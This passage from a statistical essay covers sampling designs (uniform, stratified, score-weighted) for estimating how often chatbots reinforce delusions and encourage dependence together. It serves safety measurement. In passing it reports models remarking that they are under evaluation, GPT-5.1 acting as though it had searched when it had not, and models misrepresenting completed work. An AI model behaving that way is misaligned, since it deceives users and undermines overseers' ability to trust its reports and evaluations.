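| Reinforces a delusion | 5.2 | 36 | 3.6–7.1 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm | 3.7 | 26 | 2.4–5.4 |
| Remarks that it is under evaluation | 2.2 | 15 | 1.2–3.5 |

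These estimates are useful for a single behaviour. Even the rate of reinforced delusions, which is based on about 36 replies, is probably within a factor of 1.5 of the true value. Because the graders covered all 20 behaviours, OpenAI could probably fill in the four-cell table for all 190 pairs without more sampling. Most of the "both" cells would contain zero or one, but publishing the counts would let other researchers combine them with later samples.

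Pooling the earlier deployments would add little to an estimate of how often delusions and dependence occur together. With GPT-5.2, their rates were only 3.5 and 12.6 per 100,000, so including its 200,000 conversations would raise the number of turns expected to show both by chance from 0.0117 to 0.0126.

Simulated replies could provide more data, but their errors can multiply when two forecast rates are combined. Williams and colleagues finalized their forecasts for GPT-5.4 after its release but before they looked at the measurements from live traffic. They predicted that the model would reinforce delusions in 3.1 of every 100,000 turns and encourage dependence in 10.6, but the measured rates were 5.2 and 32.1. An expected joint count based on the two forecasts would be about five times too low, so a lift that compared real joint cases with it would be about five times too high. The errors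 were usually smaller. OpenAI's summary of the study, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), gives a median error of a factor of 1.5, but if both forecasts were too low by that factor, the expected joint count would still be too low by a factor of 2.25. An investigator should therefore take the marginal rates and the joint count from the same sample.

### Why turns and conversations give different answers

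A uniform sample of turns over-represents long conversations, which affects the lift as well as the rates. Suppose 900 conversations have 2 turns each and 100 have 18 turns each. The long conversations are 10% of the total but contain 1,800 of the 3,600 turns, so about half of the sampled turns will come from them.

Now suppose that the chatbot reinforces a delusion in 1% of turns in long conversations and in 0.1% of turns in short ones, and that it encourages dependence at the same rates. Within each group, all turns are independent of one another and the two behaviours are independent too. The results still depend heavily on what the investigator draws and labels:

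| What the investigator draws and labels | Rate of each behaviour | Joint rate | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| A turn, with all turns equally likely | 0.55% | 0.005% | 1.7 |
| One random turn from a conversation, with all conversations equally likely | 0.19% | 0.001% | 3.0 |
| A whole conversation, with all conversations equally likely | 1.8% | 0.27% | 8.1 |

All of these figures are correct. The 0.55% is the share of the chatbot's replies that show the behaviour, which a developer needs to compare two models on the same traffic. The 1.8% is the share of conversations in which the user encounters it at least once. The lift in every row comes entirely from conversation length. Short and long conversations each have a lift of 1 when analysed separately, but mixing them produces a lift of 8.1 at the conversation level. Comparing a lift from one company's turns with a lift from another company's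 conversations would therefore mislead, even if the two chatbots behaved identically.

Weighting each sampled turn by 1 divided by the number of turns in its conversation converts the 0.55% into the 0.19%. It can't produce the 1.8%, because a label on one turn of an 18-turn conversation gives no direct information about the other 17. Finding out how many conversations contain both behaviours requires labelling whole conversations.

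The gap between the per-turn and per-conversation rates depends on how long conversations are and how tightly the cases cluster within them. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) used automatic detectors for abusive or toxic user messages, and at least one detector flagged 4.96% of user turns and 6.82% of conversations. A gap this small suggests that most conversations were short or that the flagged turns were concentrated in relatively few of them. If flagged turns had been spread at random over conversations of ten user turns, about 40% of conversations would have contained at least one.

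Published descriptions don't always make the sampling unit clear. Williams and colleagues describe sampling user turns uniformly. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) applies the same simulation method to a newer model. It describes sampling conversations uniformly and regenerating the final reply, but it states the results per 100,000 turns. If both descriptions are exact, a 40-turn conversation was 20 times as likely to be sampled as a 2-turn conversation in the earlier study, and equally likely in the later one.

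In the card, OpenAI forecasts that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in its family, would produce harassment in 8.6 of every 100,000 turns. This is far below the 63.4 measured for GPT-5.4, but the difference can't be attributed to the model alone because the sampling, graders and definitions may all have changed. For instance, OpenAI merged its "hate" and "harassment" test sets for this release because they overlapped. A high lift between those two categories would have reflected their definitions more than the model's behaviour.

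The card also forecasts that unacceptable replies on mental health would fall from about 0.03% to 0.02% of turns. Like the earlier study, it doesn't report how often two behaviours occur together.

### Anthropic's sample of Claude conversations

Sharma and colleagues drew 1,499,397 conversations at random from the consumer version of Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. They were studying disempowerment, by which they mean a conversation leaving the user with false beliefs, with value judgements that are not really their own, or with actions that go against their values. They call these three harms reality distortion, value judgement distortion and action distortion. A transcript rarely shows what the user went on to believe or do, so they mostly measured the potential for each harm. They also rated four "amplifying factors" that might make harm more likely: the user's vulnerability, emotional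 attachment to Claude, dependence on it, and tendency to treat it as an authority.

To reduce the cost, a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical work, and those in which the user had malicious intentions. This left 110,233 conversations, or 7.35% of the sample. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each one as none, mild, moderate or severe on all seven scales.

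Screening of this kind keeps the main advantage of a random sample, because the researchers know how many conversations the screener removed and can still express each rate as a share of all 1.5 million. But they count any relevant conversation the screener removes as harmless. To measure how often this happens, they ran both models on 5,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The screener removed 12% of the conversations that Opus rated moderate or severe on at least one scale.

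The screener's losses could be different in ordinary traffic. It removed 78% of the conversations in the test but 93% of those in the main sample, which suggests that the two sets differ considerably. If the test results do carry over, the effect on lift is small. The screener lost 11.7% of conversations with a moderate or severe distortion and 9.0% of those with a moderate or severe amplifying factor, so even if it kept every conversation that had both, the measured lift would be only about 1.24 times the true lift (1 ÷ (0.883 × 0.910)).

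Severe reality distortion, in which Claude confirms a delusion or gives the user fabricated information, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,140 in the sample. In typical cases, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that intelligence agencies were following them or that they were prophets. In about 1 in 300 conversations, the user was severely vulnerable, for example in an acute crisis. The paper shows the other severe rates only in a chart, but an article from the news site Ars Technica, reposted on SoylentNews, gives approximate values: 1 in 1,200 for attachment, 1 in 2,500 for dependence, 1 in 3,900 for treating Claude as an authority and 1 in 6,000 for action distortion.

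Sharma and colleagues also found that the more severe an amplifying factor was, the more often the conversation had a moderate or severe distortion, with few exceptions. The trend was clearest for vulnerability and dependence. Among conversations with a distortion, signs that the user had acted on it or come to believe it also became more common as each factor became more severe, most of all for attachment and for treating Claude as an authority.

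This is the closest that either company has come to publishing a joint rate, but it doesn't answer the question about delusions and dependence, because all four amplifying factors describe the user rather than the model's behaviour. A user can become dependent on a chatbot without its encouragement, or ignore that encouragement when it is given. The finding shows that distortions are more common in conversations with vulnerable or dependent users, but it doesn't show that one harmful behaviour by the model accompanies another.

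Part of the association may also come from the rating instructions. The instructions for a rating of severe reality distortion specify that the user "rarely if at all pushes back". Users who depend on Claude or treat it as an authority are probably less likely to push back, so the same false statement from Claude could receive a higher rating in their conversations. To measure two behaviours of the model, an investigator should define both by what the model wrote and record the user's reaction separately.

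### What the Anthropic sample could detect

We can calculate how informative a joint count from this sample would be. Taking severe vulnerability as 0.3% of conversations, the number that would also contain severe reality distortion by chance is

E = 1,499,397 × 0.00076 × 0.003 ≈ 3.4

Under the previous section's method, eight joint conversations would be significant at the 5% level, and the sample would have 80% power to detect a lift of about 3. OpenAI's sample could detect a lift between reinforced delusions and encouraged dependence only if the lift was about 138 or more.

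The larger sample explains little of this difference. Anthropic's sample was about twice the size of OpenAI's, but its rate of severe reality distortion was about 15 times OpenAI's rate of reinforced delusions, and its rate of severe vulnerability was about 9 times OpenAI's rate of encouraged dependence. Multiplied together, these factors make Anthropic's expected joint count almost 300 times OpenAI's. Some of the gap in rates probably comes from counting conversations instead of turns, and some from the companies' different definitions and users.

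Vulnerability is also the easiest factor to study because it is the most common. The next table repeats the calculation for two other pairs and for a lower cut-off. Sharma and colleagues grouped conversations with moderate or severe ratings into clusters. These clusters covered 7,200 conversations for reality distortion, 31,222 for vulnerability, 3,850 for dependence and 13,172 for action distortion. The right-hand columns use these counts as the totals for the whole sample.

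| Reality distortion together with | Severe only: expected by chance | Severe only: detectable lift | Moderate or severe: expected by chance | Moderate or severe: detectable lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's vulnerability | 3.4 | 3.0 | 150 | 1.2 |
| User's dependence on Claude | 0.46 | 9 | 18 | 1.7 |
| Action distortion | 0.19 | 16 | 63 | 1.3 |

Reality distortion and action distortion come closest to being a pair of model behaviours. In a typical case of action distortion, Claude writes the exact messages a user sends to a partner and says when to send them, but the rating also depends on how much the user delegates to Claude. With the lower cut-off, even a modest association between the two could be detected in the sample. Anthropic already has the ratings needed to publish a count of how often they occur together.

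However, lowering the cut-off changes what the count measures. Moderate reality distortion includes conversations in which Claude assures a user that someone's choice of emoji proves that person is in love. An association between such assurances and drafting the user's messages would be unsurprising and might be weak evidence about delusions. An investigator could report both counts, using the moderate cases to test for an association and the severe cases to estimate how often the worst combination occurs.

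Even a statistically significant lift of 1.2 or 1.7 might not show a link between the behaviours, because mixing different kinds of traffic can produce lifts of that size. About 40% of the conversations were on software development, where distortions were rare. If two behaviours never occurred in those conversations and were independent in the other 60%, the lift across the whole sample would be 1 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.7. Differences in conversation length would raise it further, because longer conversations give each behaviour more chances to appear. The severe cases that Sharma and colleagues describe often run to dozens or hundreds of exchanges. The sample is large enough to compare conversations of similar topic and length, at least at the lower cut-off. Without that comparison, a small lift would be weak evidence of a link.

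### Where uniform samples run out

An investigator can draw a uniform sample without knowing in advance what to look for. The same conversations can provide rates for every behaviour and every pair on the list, and the investigator can grade them again when somebody thinks of a new behaviour. In OpenAI's study, an automated audit of simulated traffic would have found a new behaviour in GPT-5.1 before its release, in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched for the answer. A sample selected for signs of emotional distress would probably have contained few examples of this behaviour.

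The same approach could reveal an unexpected combination of behaviours, but only if it is common enough. Williams and colleagues assumed that they would notice any new behaviour that appeared at least 10 times in their audit of about 700,000 conversations. But a behaviour with a true rate of 10 in 700,000 (0.00143%) would appear fewer than 10 times in almost half of all samples of that size. They therefore set their detection threshold at 0.00286%, a rate at which they would expect 20 cases and have only a 0.5% chance of seeing fewer than 10. They chose 0.5% so that, with up to 10 new behaviours, the chance of missing any of them would be at most 5%.

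Combinations of common behaviours could feasibly cross this threshold. Presenting false information as true and misrepresenting completed work would cross it at a lift of about 3.4. Reinforcing delusions and encouraging dependence would need a lift of about 1,700, which means that 55% of replies that reinforced a delusion would also have to encourage dependence. The audit might never find a weaker association, even one that was real and important.

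Measuring a known behaviour takes fewer cases than discovering a new one, but OpenAI states that its method can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. That rate would produce 3 or 4 cases in the GPT-5.4 sample. If delusions and dependence were independent, they would coincide in about 1 in 60 million turns. Even if they coincided 100 times as often as that (a lift of 100), the rate would be about 1 in 600,000, a third of OpenAI's limit.

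More sampling would eventually overcome this, but nearly all of the extra effort would go into harmless conversations. At the GPT-5.4 rates, a grader has to label about 19,000 turns to find one that reinforces a delusion. A screener like Anthropic's lowers the cost of checking each conversation, but it can't add conversations with both behaviours to a sample that contains none.

*PosteriorBench* (2026) tests methods of finding rare behaviour in language models that deliberately generate more transcripts with a chosen behaviour, because collecting enough examples through ordinary sampling becomes impractical as the behaviour gets rarer. Williams and colleagues note that a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a sample of one million. They similarly propose that future studies of deployment traffic use stratified sampling to draw more heavily from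 the traffic where failures are likely, and then correct the estimated rates for the uneven selection.

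## Stratified and score-weighted samples

An investigator can find more joint cases for the same effort by sampling suspicious conversations at a higher rate than ordinary ones. The results are then weighted to correct for the unequal rates. Stratified sampling sets one rate for each group of conversations, while score-weighted sampling sets a separate probability for each conversation. Both give every conversation some chance of selection, unlike a review of only flagged conversations.

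Suppose a chatbot holds 10 million conversations. It reinforces a delusion in 10,000 of them, encourages dependence in 10,000, and does both in 100. Chance alone would produce 10 joint cases, so the lift, the ratio of actual to expected joint cases, is 10. The investigator can label only 50,000 conversations. A uniform sample of that size contains 0.5 joint cases on average, and 61% of such samples contain none. The relative standard error of the estimated joint rate, its typical sampling error as a percentage of the true value, is 141%.

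### Weighting the four cells

Now suppose the investigator can pick out 100,000 conversations, 1% of the total, that show signs of both behaviours. Perhaps the user mentions a conspiracy and also complains that nobody listens. This high-risk group, or stratum, holds 80 of the 100 joint cases and 1,000 of the 10,000 cases of each behaviour. The investigator labels 10,000 conversations from it and 40,000 from the other 9.9 million. A typical result would be:

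| Cell | High-risk sample (weight 10) | Low-risk sample (weight 247.5) | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both behaviours | 8 | 0 | 80 |
| Reinforces a delusion only | 92 | 36 | 9,830 |
| Encourages dependence only | 92 | 36 | 9,830 |
| Neither | 9,808 | 39,928 | 9,980,260 |

The last column uses the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which adds up the design weights of the sampled conversations in each cell. Without the weights, the joint rate would be 8 in 50,000, or 20 times the weighted estimate, and the lift would be 21.6 instead of 8.1. The weighted lift is below the true lift of 10 mainly because this sample, by chance, missed all 20 joint cases in the low-risk stratum.

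The Hansen–Hurwitz estimator suits sampling programs that make separate draws and can pick the same conversation twice. If each of m draws picks conversation i with probability p_i, the estimator calculates the number of conversations in a cell by adding up 1 ÷ p_i over the draws that landed there and dividing by m. Xu, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) note in *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* that the same formula is a standard approximation for sampling without repeats if each item has only a small chance of selection.

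Lift combines four weighted quantities:

lift = (weighted joint cases × weighted total) ÷ (weighted cases of A × weighted cases of B)

The lift is calculated from the joint rate and the separate rates of the two behaviours, so an error in any of the three carries over into it. In a uniform sample, nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the joint count, because the investigator expects 0.5 joint cases but about 50 cases of each behaviour. Sampling only the high-risk stratum would make the joint count much more precise, but it would miss the 9,000 cases of each behaviour elsewhere, so it could not give a lift for the traffic as a whole.

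### How to divide the labels between strata

For the joint rate alone, there is a best way to divide a fixed number of labels. Let W be a stratum's share of all conversations, P the joint rate within it and n the number of labels it receives. The variance of the estimated joint rate is

variance = sum over strata of W² × P × (1 − P) ÷ n

Write a for W² × P × (1 − P), so that each stratum contributes a ÷ n. One more label in a stratum reduces its contribution by about a ÷ n². If this reduction were larger in one stratum than in another, moving a label between them would lower the total variance. At the optimum, a ÷ n² is therefore the same everywhere, which means that n is proportional to the square root of a:

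n is proportional to W × √(P × (1 − P))

This rule is called Neyman allocation, after Jerzy Neyman, who published it in 1934. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) derives it in the same way and contrasts it with proportional allocation, which assigns labels to each stratum in proportion to its size. Neyman allocation can be much more precise, but unlike proportional allocation, it requires an estimate of the variation within each stratum.

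For rare behaviours, √(P × (1 − P)) is almost equal to √P, so a stratum with a joint rate 100 times higher should have a sampling rate 10 times higher. In the example, the joint rate is about 400 times higher in the high-risk stratum, so the best sampling rate is about 20 times higher. This allocates 8,365 labels to the high-risk stratum and 41,635 to the low-risk one. The variance is 3.5 times lower than with a uniform sample, but the relative standard error is still 76%.

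The next table shows how the result depends on the number of joint cases in the high-risk stratum. Each row uses the best division of the 50,000 labels.

| Joint cases in the high-risk stratum | Labels used there | Reduction in variance | Relative standard error | Share of variance from the low-risk stratum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 of 100 | 4,565 | 1.7-fold | 109% | 91% |
| 80 of 100 | 8,365 | 3.5-fold | 76% | 83% |
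| 90 of 100 | 11,579 | 6-fold | 58% | 77% |
| 99 of 100 | 24,994 | 25-fold | 28% | 50% |
| 100 of 100 | 50,000 | 100-fold | 14% | 0% |

These figures leave out a small correction for labelling a sizeable part of a stratum. *Optimal sampling for design-based estimators of regression models* (2021) includes this correction in its variance formula. With it, the last two errors would be about 26% and 10%.

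### Why the missed cases dominate the error

The high-risk stratum contains 80 joint cases, and each one the investigator finds counts as 12 conversations, while each one found in the low-risk stratum counts as 238. About 92% of samples contain no joint case from the low-risk stratum, and their estimates cluster around 80. The other 8% usually contain one, which raises the estimate above 300. The estimator is unbiased because these high estimates balance the many slightly low ones, but an investigator who draws only one sample will get either a slightly low estimate or a high one.

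When 99 of the 100 joint cases are in the high-risk stratum, the single remaining case contributes half of the variance. A short formula shows why. If the high-risk stratum contains a share W of the conversations and a share A of the joint cases, then for rare behaviours

variance compared with a uniform sample ≈ (√(W × A) + √((1 − W) × (1 − A)))²

The joint rate drops out, so the relative gain does not depend on how rare the joint cases are. If W is small, the result cannot fall much below 1 − A. A stratum that misses 20% of the joint cases can therefore reduce the variance by at most about fivefold, even if it is tiny and nearly every conversation in it is a joint case.

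Kalton and Anderson (1986), in *Sampling Rare Populations*, calculated the gains from stratified sampling for a trait found in 5% of people. If one fifth of the population contained 80% of the people with the trait, Neyman allocation reduced the variance by only 32%. They warned that when the low-risk stratum is large, even a small proportion of missed cases there can be a substantial part of the rare population. In the chatbot example, the low-risk stratum has one joint case per 495,000 conversations, but such cases make up a fifth of all joint cases.

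Broadening the high-risk stratum to capture more joint cases therefore usually reduces variance more than raising the joint rate within it. If the stratum grows from 1% to 5% of traffic and captures 95 joint cases instead of 80, its joint rate falls by about three quarters, but the variance goes from about 3.5 times lower than with a uniform sample to about 5.3 times lower.

The optimal division of labels among strata depends on joint rates that nobody knows beforehand. Lumley and Chen (2022), in *Choosing good subsamples for regression modelling*, describe sampling in waves, where researchers use the first labels to estimate these unknown quantities and then plan the rest of the sample. One study of 10,335 children's health records used six waves to choose 996 records for checking, with about half of the checks in the first two waves. A first wave that is too small gives poor estimates,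 while one that is too large may use more labels in some strata than the optimal division would.

For very rare pairs, a first wave can estimate the joint rate in the high-risk stratum but not in the low-risk one. Even 40,000 labels in the low-risk stratum would probably not be enough to distinguish 20 joint cases from 1. A wrong guess about how the joint cases divide between the strata is not disastrous, however. If the investigator plans for 99 joint cases in the high-risk stratum and there are 80, the relative standard error is 91% instead of the best possible 76%. If the investigator plans for 80 and there are 99, it is 38% instead of 28%.

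The formula can also assign a stratum more labels than it has conversations, as *Optimal two-phase sampling designs for generalized raking estimators* (2025) points out. If the 99 cases were in a stratum of only 10,000 conversations, Neyman allocation would assign that stratum about 11,900 labels. The investigator should then label the whole stratum and use the remaining labels in other strata.

### Dividing the labels when the goal is lift

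Neyman's rule also works for lift if the investigator replaces the joint label with a number that measures how strongly each conversation affects the estimate. Lumley and Chen explain how to do this with influence functions, which describe how much an estimate changes when one observation gets slightly more weight. For the logarithm of lift, the influence of a conversation is

h = 1AB ÷ pAB − 1A ÷ pA − 1B ÷ pB + 1

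Here 1AB is 1 if the conversation contains both behaviours and 0 otherwise, 1A and 1B are the same indicators for behaviours A and B, and the p's are the corresponding rates. In the example, pAB is 0.00001, and pA and pB are both 0.001. The influence is 98,001 for a conversation with both behaviours, −999 for one with a single behaviour, and 1 for one with neither. Each stratum should receive labels in proportion to its size times the standard deviation of h within it.

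When the high-risk stratum holds 80 joint cases, this hardly changes the plan, because the 20 missed cases still cause most of the error. When it holds 99, errors in the marginal rates start to affect the lift noticeably. Dividing the labels equally, which is best for the joint rate, gives errors of 28% for the joint rate, 19% for each marginal rate and about 38% for the lift. Moving 6,400 labels back to the low-risk stratum reduces the error in the lift to 37%. At that precision, if the true lift were 10, a typical 95% interval would run from about 5 to 21.

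A big uniform sample, if one already exists, can improve the estimate more. With 700,000 uniform labels (the sample size for GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's study), each marginal rate in this example would have an error of about 4%. The investigator could use the targeted sample for the joint rate alone, and the error in the lift would fall to about 29%. This works only if both samples come from the same traffic and period and the same grader labels both.

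### Drawing conversations by score

Stratified sampling gives every conversation in a stratum the same chance of being drawn, even if some are much more suspicious than others. In score-weighted sampling, an automatic classifier scores every conversation, and the investigator draws each one with a probability that depends on its score. This is a form of importance sampling, a general method that samples more often where the interesting cases are and then uses weights to correct for the uneven sampling.

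Liu (2019), in *Estimating the prevalence of rare events*, explains how YouTube used this method to estimate how many videos broke its rules. Applied to the joint rate, let g be the probability that a conversation contains both behaviours, given its features, and q the probability of drawing it. The part of the variance that the investigator can control is proportional to the sum of g ÷ q over all conversations. Minimising this sum, with the draw probabilities adding up to 1, gives

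q is proportional to √g

A conversation that is 100 times as likely to be a joint case should therefore be 10 times as likely to enter the sample. Sampling in direct proportion to g would draw too few of the conversations that are unlikely to be joint cases, and any joint case among them would have a very large weight. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (2026) presents this rule as the continuous version of Neyman allocation.

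If the investigator divides by the sum of the weights instead of the known number of draws, the square-root rule is nearly optimal but not exactly so. Sawade, Landwehr and colleagues (2010) proved in *Active Risk Estimation* that the best draw probability for that estimator is proportional to the root mean square difference between an item's outcome and the overall average, given the item's features. The two rules give almost the same probabilities when the average is as low as 1 in 100,000.

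*Needle in a Haystack* (Marchant and Rubinstein, 2020) provides the theory needed for lift. Its results cover any smooth function of several rates, such as the Fowlkes–Mallows index, which divides a joint rate by the square root of the product of two marginal rates. Lift has the same form without the square root. Marchant and Rubinstein prove that the weighted estimate approaches the true value as the sample grows, and show how to calculate its variance from the errors in the separate rates.

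The best draw probability for the logarithm of lift is proportional to the root mean square of h, given the conversation's features:

q is proportional to √(98,001² × P(both) + 999² × P(exactly one) + P(neither))

In the running example, a hypothetical score that was always right would make a conversation with both behaviours 98 times as likely to enter the sample as one with a single behaviour, and a conversation with a single behaviour 999 times as likely as one with neither. These ratios would nearly offset the differences in how common the conversations are, so each of the four cells would receive about a quarter of the draws. Lumley and Chen use the same reasoning to explain a familiar medical design that compares equal numbers of people with and without a rare disease.

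For estimating the joint rate alone, that perfect score would select only cases where both behaviours occur. An investigator who plans only for the joint rate may later find that the sample has too few cases of just one behaviour to determine whether the two occur together more often than expected by chance.

### Combining two single-behaviour scores

A developer may already have one classifier for reinforced delusions and another for encouraged dependence, but none for the combination. If each score is an accurate probability, their product is the probability of both behaviours, provided that the behaviours are independent given the features the classifiers use. This condition comes close to assuming how often the behaviours occur together, which is the quantity being estimated. If one behaviour makes the other more likely in ways that the features do not capture, the product is too low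 for many cases where both occur.

A greater danger is that one classifier misses its behaviour completely. Suppose two conversations are both joint cases. The first scored 0.5 for both delusion and dependence, while the second scored 0.5 for delusion but only 0.0001 for dependence, perhaps because the chatbot encouraged dependence in unusual words. If we draw conversations with probability proportional to the square root of the product of their two scores, the second is 71 times less likely to enter the sample, and its weight is 71 times larger if it does.

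Adding the scores avoids most of this problem. The sums are 1 and about 0.5, so the second conversation is only 1.4 times less likely to enter the sample. However, a high sum often means one behaviour rather than two. Conversations with exactly one behaviour outnumber joint cases by 198 to 1 in the example, so most of the suspicious conversations labelled because of a high sum will have only one behaviour. Labelling them does little to improve the estimate of the joint rate, but it improves the estimates of the marginal rates and therefore of the lift.

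A score trained to predict the pair could pick up patterns that neither classifier detects, such as a conversation that moves from a secret discovery to cutting off friends. Such a score is hard to train because only 100 of the 10 million conversations contain both behaviours. *Active sampling* (Imberg, Yang and colleagues, 2022) proposes a method that alternates between collecting labels and improving the predictions that guide the next draws. A developer could draw a first batch using the two existing scores, label it, train a pair score on the joint cases found, and use that score to draw later batches. Each conversation must keep the weight from the batch in which it was sampled.

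The formula for lift suggests using all of these scores together. A pair score gives P(both), the two single scores give P(exactly one), and the last term gives every conversation a small chance of selection. Until there are enough joint cases to train a pair score, the product of the single scores could serve as a provisional P(both), but it should not be the only basis for selecting conversations.

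These methods depend on scores that behave like probabilities. Liu warns that developers often train classifiers on data with extra positive examples, which makes the scores too high. Developers can correct this by grouping past conversations by score and calculating the real share of positives in each group, or by fitting a smooth curve through the same data. When Sawade and colleagues estimated a spam filter's error rate, 70 well-chosen emails gave about as accurate an estimate as 200 random ones. But with a type of classifier that sometimes made errors with high confidence, the chosen sample gave a worse estimate than a random one because it rarely included those errors.

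### Probability floors and extreme weights

Liu describes a protection against scores that miss cases. The investigator draws a fixed share λ of the sample uniformly and the rest according to the score. This limits each conversation's weight to at most 1 ÷ λ times what it would be in a uniform sample. Liu suggests setting λ between 0.1 and 0.5.

In the example, each conversation in a uniform sample represents 200 others like it. With λ at 0.1, the largest possible weight is 2,000, so a single joint case with a very low score could add 2,000 to the estimate when the true value is 100. With λ at 0.5, it could add 400. Without a floor, a joint case with one thousandth of the uniform chance of selection would add 200,000.

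The floor λ also has to be large enough for the cases that the score misses. If the score is close to zero for a share M of the joint cases, those cases alone produce a variance of about M ÷ λ times that of a uniform sample. With a floor of 10%, a score that misses 20% of the joint cases therefore gives at least twice the variance of uniform sampling. λ should be at least as large as the share of joint cases that the score might plausibly miss.

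The usual warning sign for uneven weights is the effective sample size, which the statistician Leslie Kish popularised:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² ÷ (sum of squared weights)

The effective sample size equals the number of labels when all the weights are the same and falls as they become more uneven. It can mislead when counting rare cases. Of the stratified designs above, the one with 80 joint cases in its high-risk stratum has an effective sample size of about 42,000. The one with 99 has an effective sample size of only about 26,000, but it estimates the joint rate far more precisely.

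The effective sample size is more informative when calculated for the joint cases alone. Suppose the first design finds seven joint cases in the high-risk stratum, each with a weight of 12, and one in the low-risk stratum with a weight of 238. The effective number of joint cases is only 1.8, because the low-risk case accounts for about three quarters of the estimate. The investigator should reread that conversation before publishing the result.

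When a sample has no joint case in the low-risk stratum, the estimate looks more precise than it is. In the first design, the usual formula would give a standard error of about 31 joint cases, when the true figure is 76. In a simulation by Liu with 1,000 labels, the calculated standard error was on average 40% too small when the low-risk group contained no positives. In another simulation, with five strata, intervals based on the normal distribution performed poorly until the sample reached about 100,000. Liu preferred a stratified version of the Wilson interval, which allows for unseen cases.

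An investigator who reports an estimate of 80 joint cases should also report a separate upper limit for the low-risk stratum, to show how uncertain the estimate is. Finding no joint case among 41,635 labels is compatible, at 95% confidence, with as many as 710 joint cases among the 9.9 million conversations.

Liu also recommends post-stratification, which means calculating the rate within each score group and then averaging the rates, weighted by each group's known share of traffic. This corrects for a group that happens to receive too many or too few draws. It also helps if some labels are missing, as long as the unlabelled conversations resemble the labelled ones with similar scores. At YouTube, importance sampling with post-stratification more than tripled the number of positives and made the intervals over 30% narrower. Liu advises against using many groups, because a group without positives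 contributes little information.

### Pinterest's daily measurements

The image-sharing platform Pinterest has run score-weighted sampling every day for more than a year. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which uses a language model to label the sample and estimates the share of all views that go to content breaking a given policy. The system measures each policy separately, so the paper contains no joint rates.

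The sampling weight of an item is

w = C^ν × (s^γ + ε)

C is the number of times users saw the item that day, and s is its risk score. The exponent ν controls how strongly the sampling favours popular items, γ controls how strongly it favours high scores, and the small number ε keeps it possible to sample items with very low scores. Items without a score receive a typical one, such as the day's median. Pinterest sets both exponents to 1.

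The system reads the day's items once. For each item, it draws a random number U between 0 and 1 and calculates −log(U) ÷ w, where w is the item's weight. It keeps the items with the smallest results, so items with larger weights are more likely to be selected. The researchers save the cut-off so they can later work out each item's approximate chance of selection.

Compared with sampling by views alone, the scores raised the share of violating items in the sample 6.0-fold, 11.4-fold and 10.8-fold for three policies. Dobi and colleagues keep the actual rates confidential, so they studied the precision of the method in a simulation of 300,000 items, of which 0.5% broke the policy. Each sample contained 10,000 draws:

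| Exponent on the score (γ) | Violating items in the sample | Width of the interval | Effective sample size ÷ draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | widest of the first three | not reported |
| 1 | 1.9% | 46% narrower than at 0 | 0.43 |
| 2 | not reported | about 15% narrower than at 1 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 20% | 2.9 times as wide as at 1 | 0.01 |

With γ at 4, violating items made up a fifth of the sample, yet the estimate was worse than with no score, because a few violating items with low scores had weights large enough to dominate the result. The number of violating items in a sample is therefore a poor guide to precision on its own.

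The square-root rule applies to the true probability that an item broke the policy, and the score was not itself a probability, so the best exponent was not 0.5. In the simulation, the score distributions that the researchers chose made the odds of a violation rise with s ÷ (1 − s) to the power of 4.5. At low scores, the square root of the true probability therefore rose roughly as the score to the power of 2.25, which is close to the exponents that worked well and far below 4.

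Dobi and colleagues also tested what happens when a score gets worse over time. Moderate deterioration made the interval 27% wider and severe deterioration made it 63% wider, while the bias stayed below 0.3% of the true rate. A worse score makes the estimate less precise but does not shift it, because the weights depend only on how the items entered the sample. The loss of precision did not show up in the effective sample size, which stayed at 0.43 of the draws under moderate deterioration and rose to 0.49 under severe deterioration, while the share of positives fell from 1.9% to 0.8%. Pinterest therefore also monitors the number of positives.

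Suppose one score raised the share of reinforced delusions in a sample of chatbot turns 6.0-fold, another raised the share of encouraged dependence 10.8-fold, and the investigator multiplied the two weights. If the scores were unrelated, the share of turns with both behaviours would rise about 65-fold. At the GPT-5.4 rates, a sample of 700,000 turns would then contain about 0.76 such turns by chance, compared with 0.0117 in a uniform sample. Three such turns would be significant, and the minimum detectable lift would fall from 138 to about 5.7.

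This figure is optimistic, because both scores would probably be high in the same emotional conversations, including harmless ones, which would reduce the gain. Using both scores would also make the weights more uneven. If each score alone reduced the effective sample size to 0.43 of the draws, as in the simulation, the two together would reduce it to about 0.18. The calculation also assumes that the marginal rates are known and that the grader makes no mistakes. Still, it suggests that a developer with two reasonable scores could detect the stronger associations that Akpinar and colleagues found, such as a lift of 15.3, with a sample as large as one OpenAI has already labelled. Even under these favourable assumptions, the developer would miss a lift of 3.6, the weakest they found, about half the time.

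Xu and colleagues at Pinterest have since used the same labels to estimate the share of positives among items with similar scores, then applied these shares to the score distributions of other groups of users. In about 300 checks, the 95% interval contained the estimate from direct labelling 92% of the time. But when an experiment filtered out high-scoring items, the estimated drop in the target content was 27% with this method and 19% with direct labelling. A chatbot developer should be careful about reusing such shares after a model update, because the new model may behave differently in conversations with the same score.

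### Sampling new outputs instead of existing logs

AI safety researchers also use importance sampling on newly generated text instead of stored conversations. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimated how likely a model was to give a harmful answer to a particular prompt. They altered the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, generated answers from the altered model, and weighted each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one.

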